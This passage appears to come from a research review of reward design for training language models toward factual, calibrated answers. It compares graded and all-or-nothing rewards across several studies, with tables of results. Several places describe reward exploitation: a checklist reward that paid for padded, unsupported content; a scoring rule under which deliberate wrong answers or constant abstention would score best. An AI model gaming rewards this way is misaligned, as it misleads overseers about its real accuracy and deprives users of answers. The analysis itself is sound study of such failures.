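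Rewards based on a checklist can be exploited too. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared a reward that gave credit for each criterion met with one that also deducted credit for incorrect content. The first produced higher rewards during training but a lower average score on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). The study suggests that longer answers earned more credit even when some of the added content was unsupported. GAMUT's scoring rule similarly deducts credit when an answer contradicts a check.

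### Do the gains hold up?

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with both kinds of reward, this time including detail and relevance in the continuous one. They measured combined precision and recall on five tests of long answers.

| Model | Original | Continuous reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
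| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. Luo, Peng and colleagues also did not find the large drop in false claims that Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported. In biographies by Qwen3 8B, the supported share of claims fell from 30.7% to 29.6% after training with the all-or-nothing reward, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 54.2%. The two teams used different claim checkers, and Luo, Peng and colleagues may have spent less effort tuning these models because they trained them as baselines for their own method.

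Amatya and colleagues tested five factuality methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and none improved the model substantially. One was the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In their reproduction of it, 34.2% of the claims in biographies were supported, compared with 35.1% before training. They ran only about a tenth of the original training steps, so their result doesn't refute the original one.

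The results also show that precision can be misleading. FAITH, a method designed around short answers, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies (37.4%) because it averaged only 0.6 claims per biography. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the *Learning to Reason* method. They were about as common with the other methods that wrote long answers, so the reward may not have caused them.

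The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered the share of claims rated as supported by about 20 percentage points and changed the ranking. A model trained on one source of evidence may partly learn what that source happens to contain.

### When almost every answer fails

A model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward if every answer in a group contains an error. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers passed a strict check. An answer that earned 92% of the available marks got the same zero as a useless one. If passes occurred at random, about 98% of the groups of six answers would contain none. Graded rewards gave 62.2% of the answers a score above zero, so most groups had different scores for the model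 to learn from.

A single middle grade may be enough to solve the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained agents on multi-step tasks with a continuous reward, a binary reward, or a reward limited to 0, 0.5 and 1. The three-level reward kept 96% of the continuous reward's advantage over the binary one. The binary reward left the agents worse than before training in four of five runs. These tasks did not test factual knowledge, but they involve the same problem.

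*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factual accuracy of the model's reasoning steps to a binary reward for the final answer. Two wrong answers can then get different rewards if the reasoning behind one is more factually accurate.

Partial credit can also slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies outputs that must satisfy two conditions and compares giving half a point for each with rewarding only outputs that satisfy both. If the model already satisfies one condition much more often than both, half credit can train it to satisfy only that one. Similarly, a model trained on factual questions might keep answering "the 1960s" and never learn to answer "1969". Partial credit works better in other cases, such as when one condition is much easier than the other and fully correct outputs are too rare for the model to learn from the all-or-nothing reward.

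### Is the best measure also the best reward?

The experiments show that a good measure can be a bad reward, and the reverse. The logarithmic score is a standard measure of the accuracy of stated probabilities. If it replaced the Brier score in Damani and colleagues' reward, an answer with an honestly reported 40% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.27. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score 0.

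The reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it gives "I don't know" the same full mark as a correct answer. A model that never answered would get a perfect score on a test scored this way. The reward worked in training because the model initially answered nearly every question and the penalty for drifting kept it close to that behaviour.

Training on the rule used for measurement doesn't always produce the best score either. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained three versions of Llama, each with a different reward for abstaining. The table, calculated from their published results, shows how each version would score on CRAG if the final test gave −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points for an abstention.

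| Reward for abstaining in training | Abstained | Incorrect | Score if worth −0.5 | Score if worth 0 | Score if worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 15.4% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 24.0% | 19.4% | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

The matching reward produces the best score in the last two columns. But when the test deducts half a point for abstaining, the model trained with a neutral reward scores 2 points higher than the one trained with that deduction. This gap could be due to chance, though it shows that training with the test's own scoring rule doesn't guarantee the best score.

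None of these experiments varied *w*, the credit for a partly correct short answer, so they don't show whether the *w* that best measures a model's knowledge would also be best for training it. The two could differ because a scoring rule used as a reward has to work for the answers the model learns to give to earn it, as well as those it already gives, and the scores must vary among answers to the same question.
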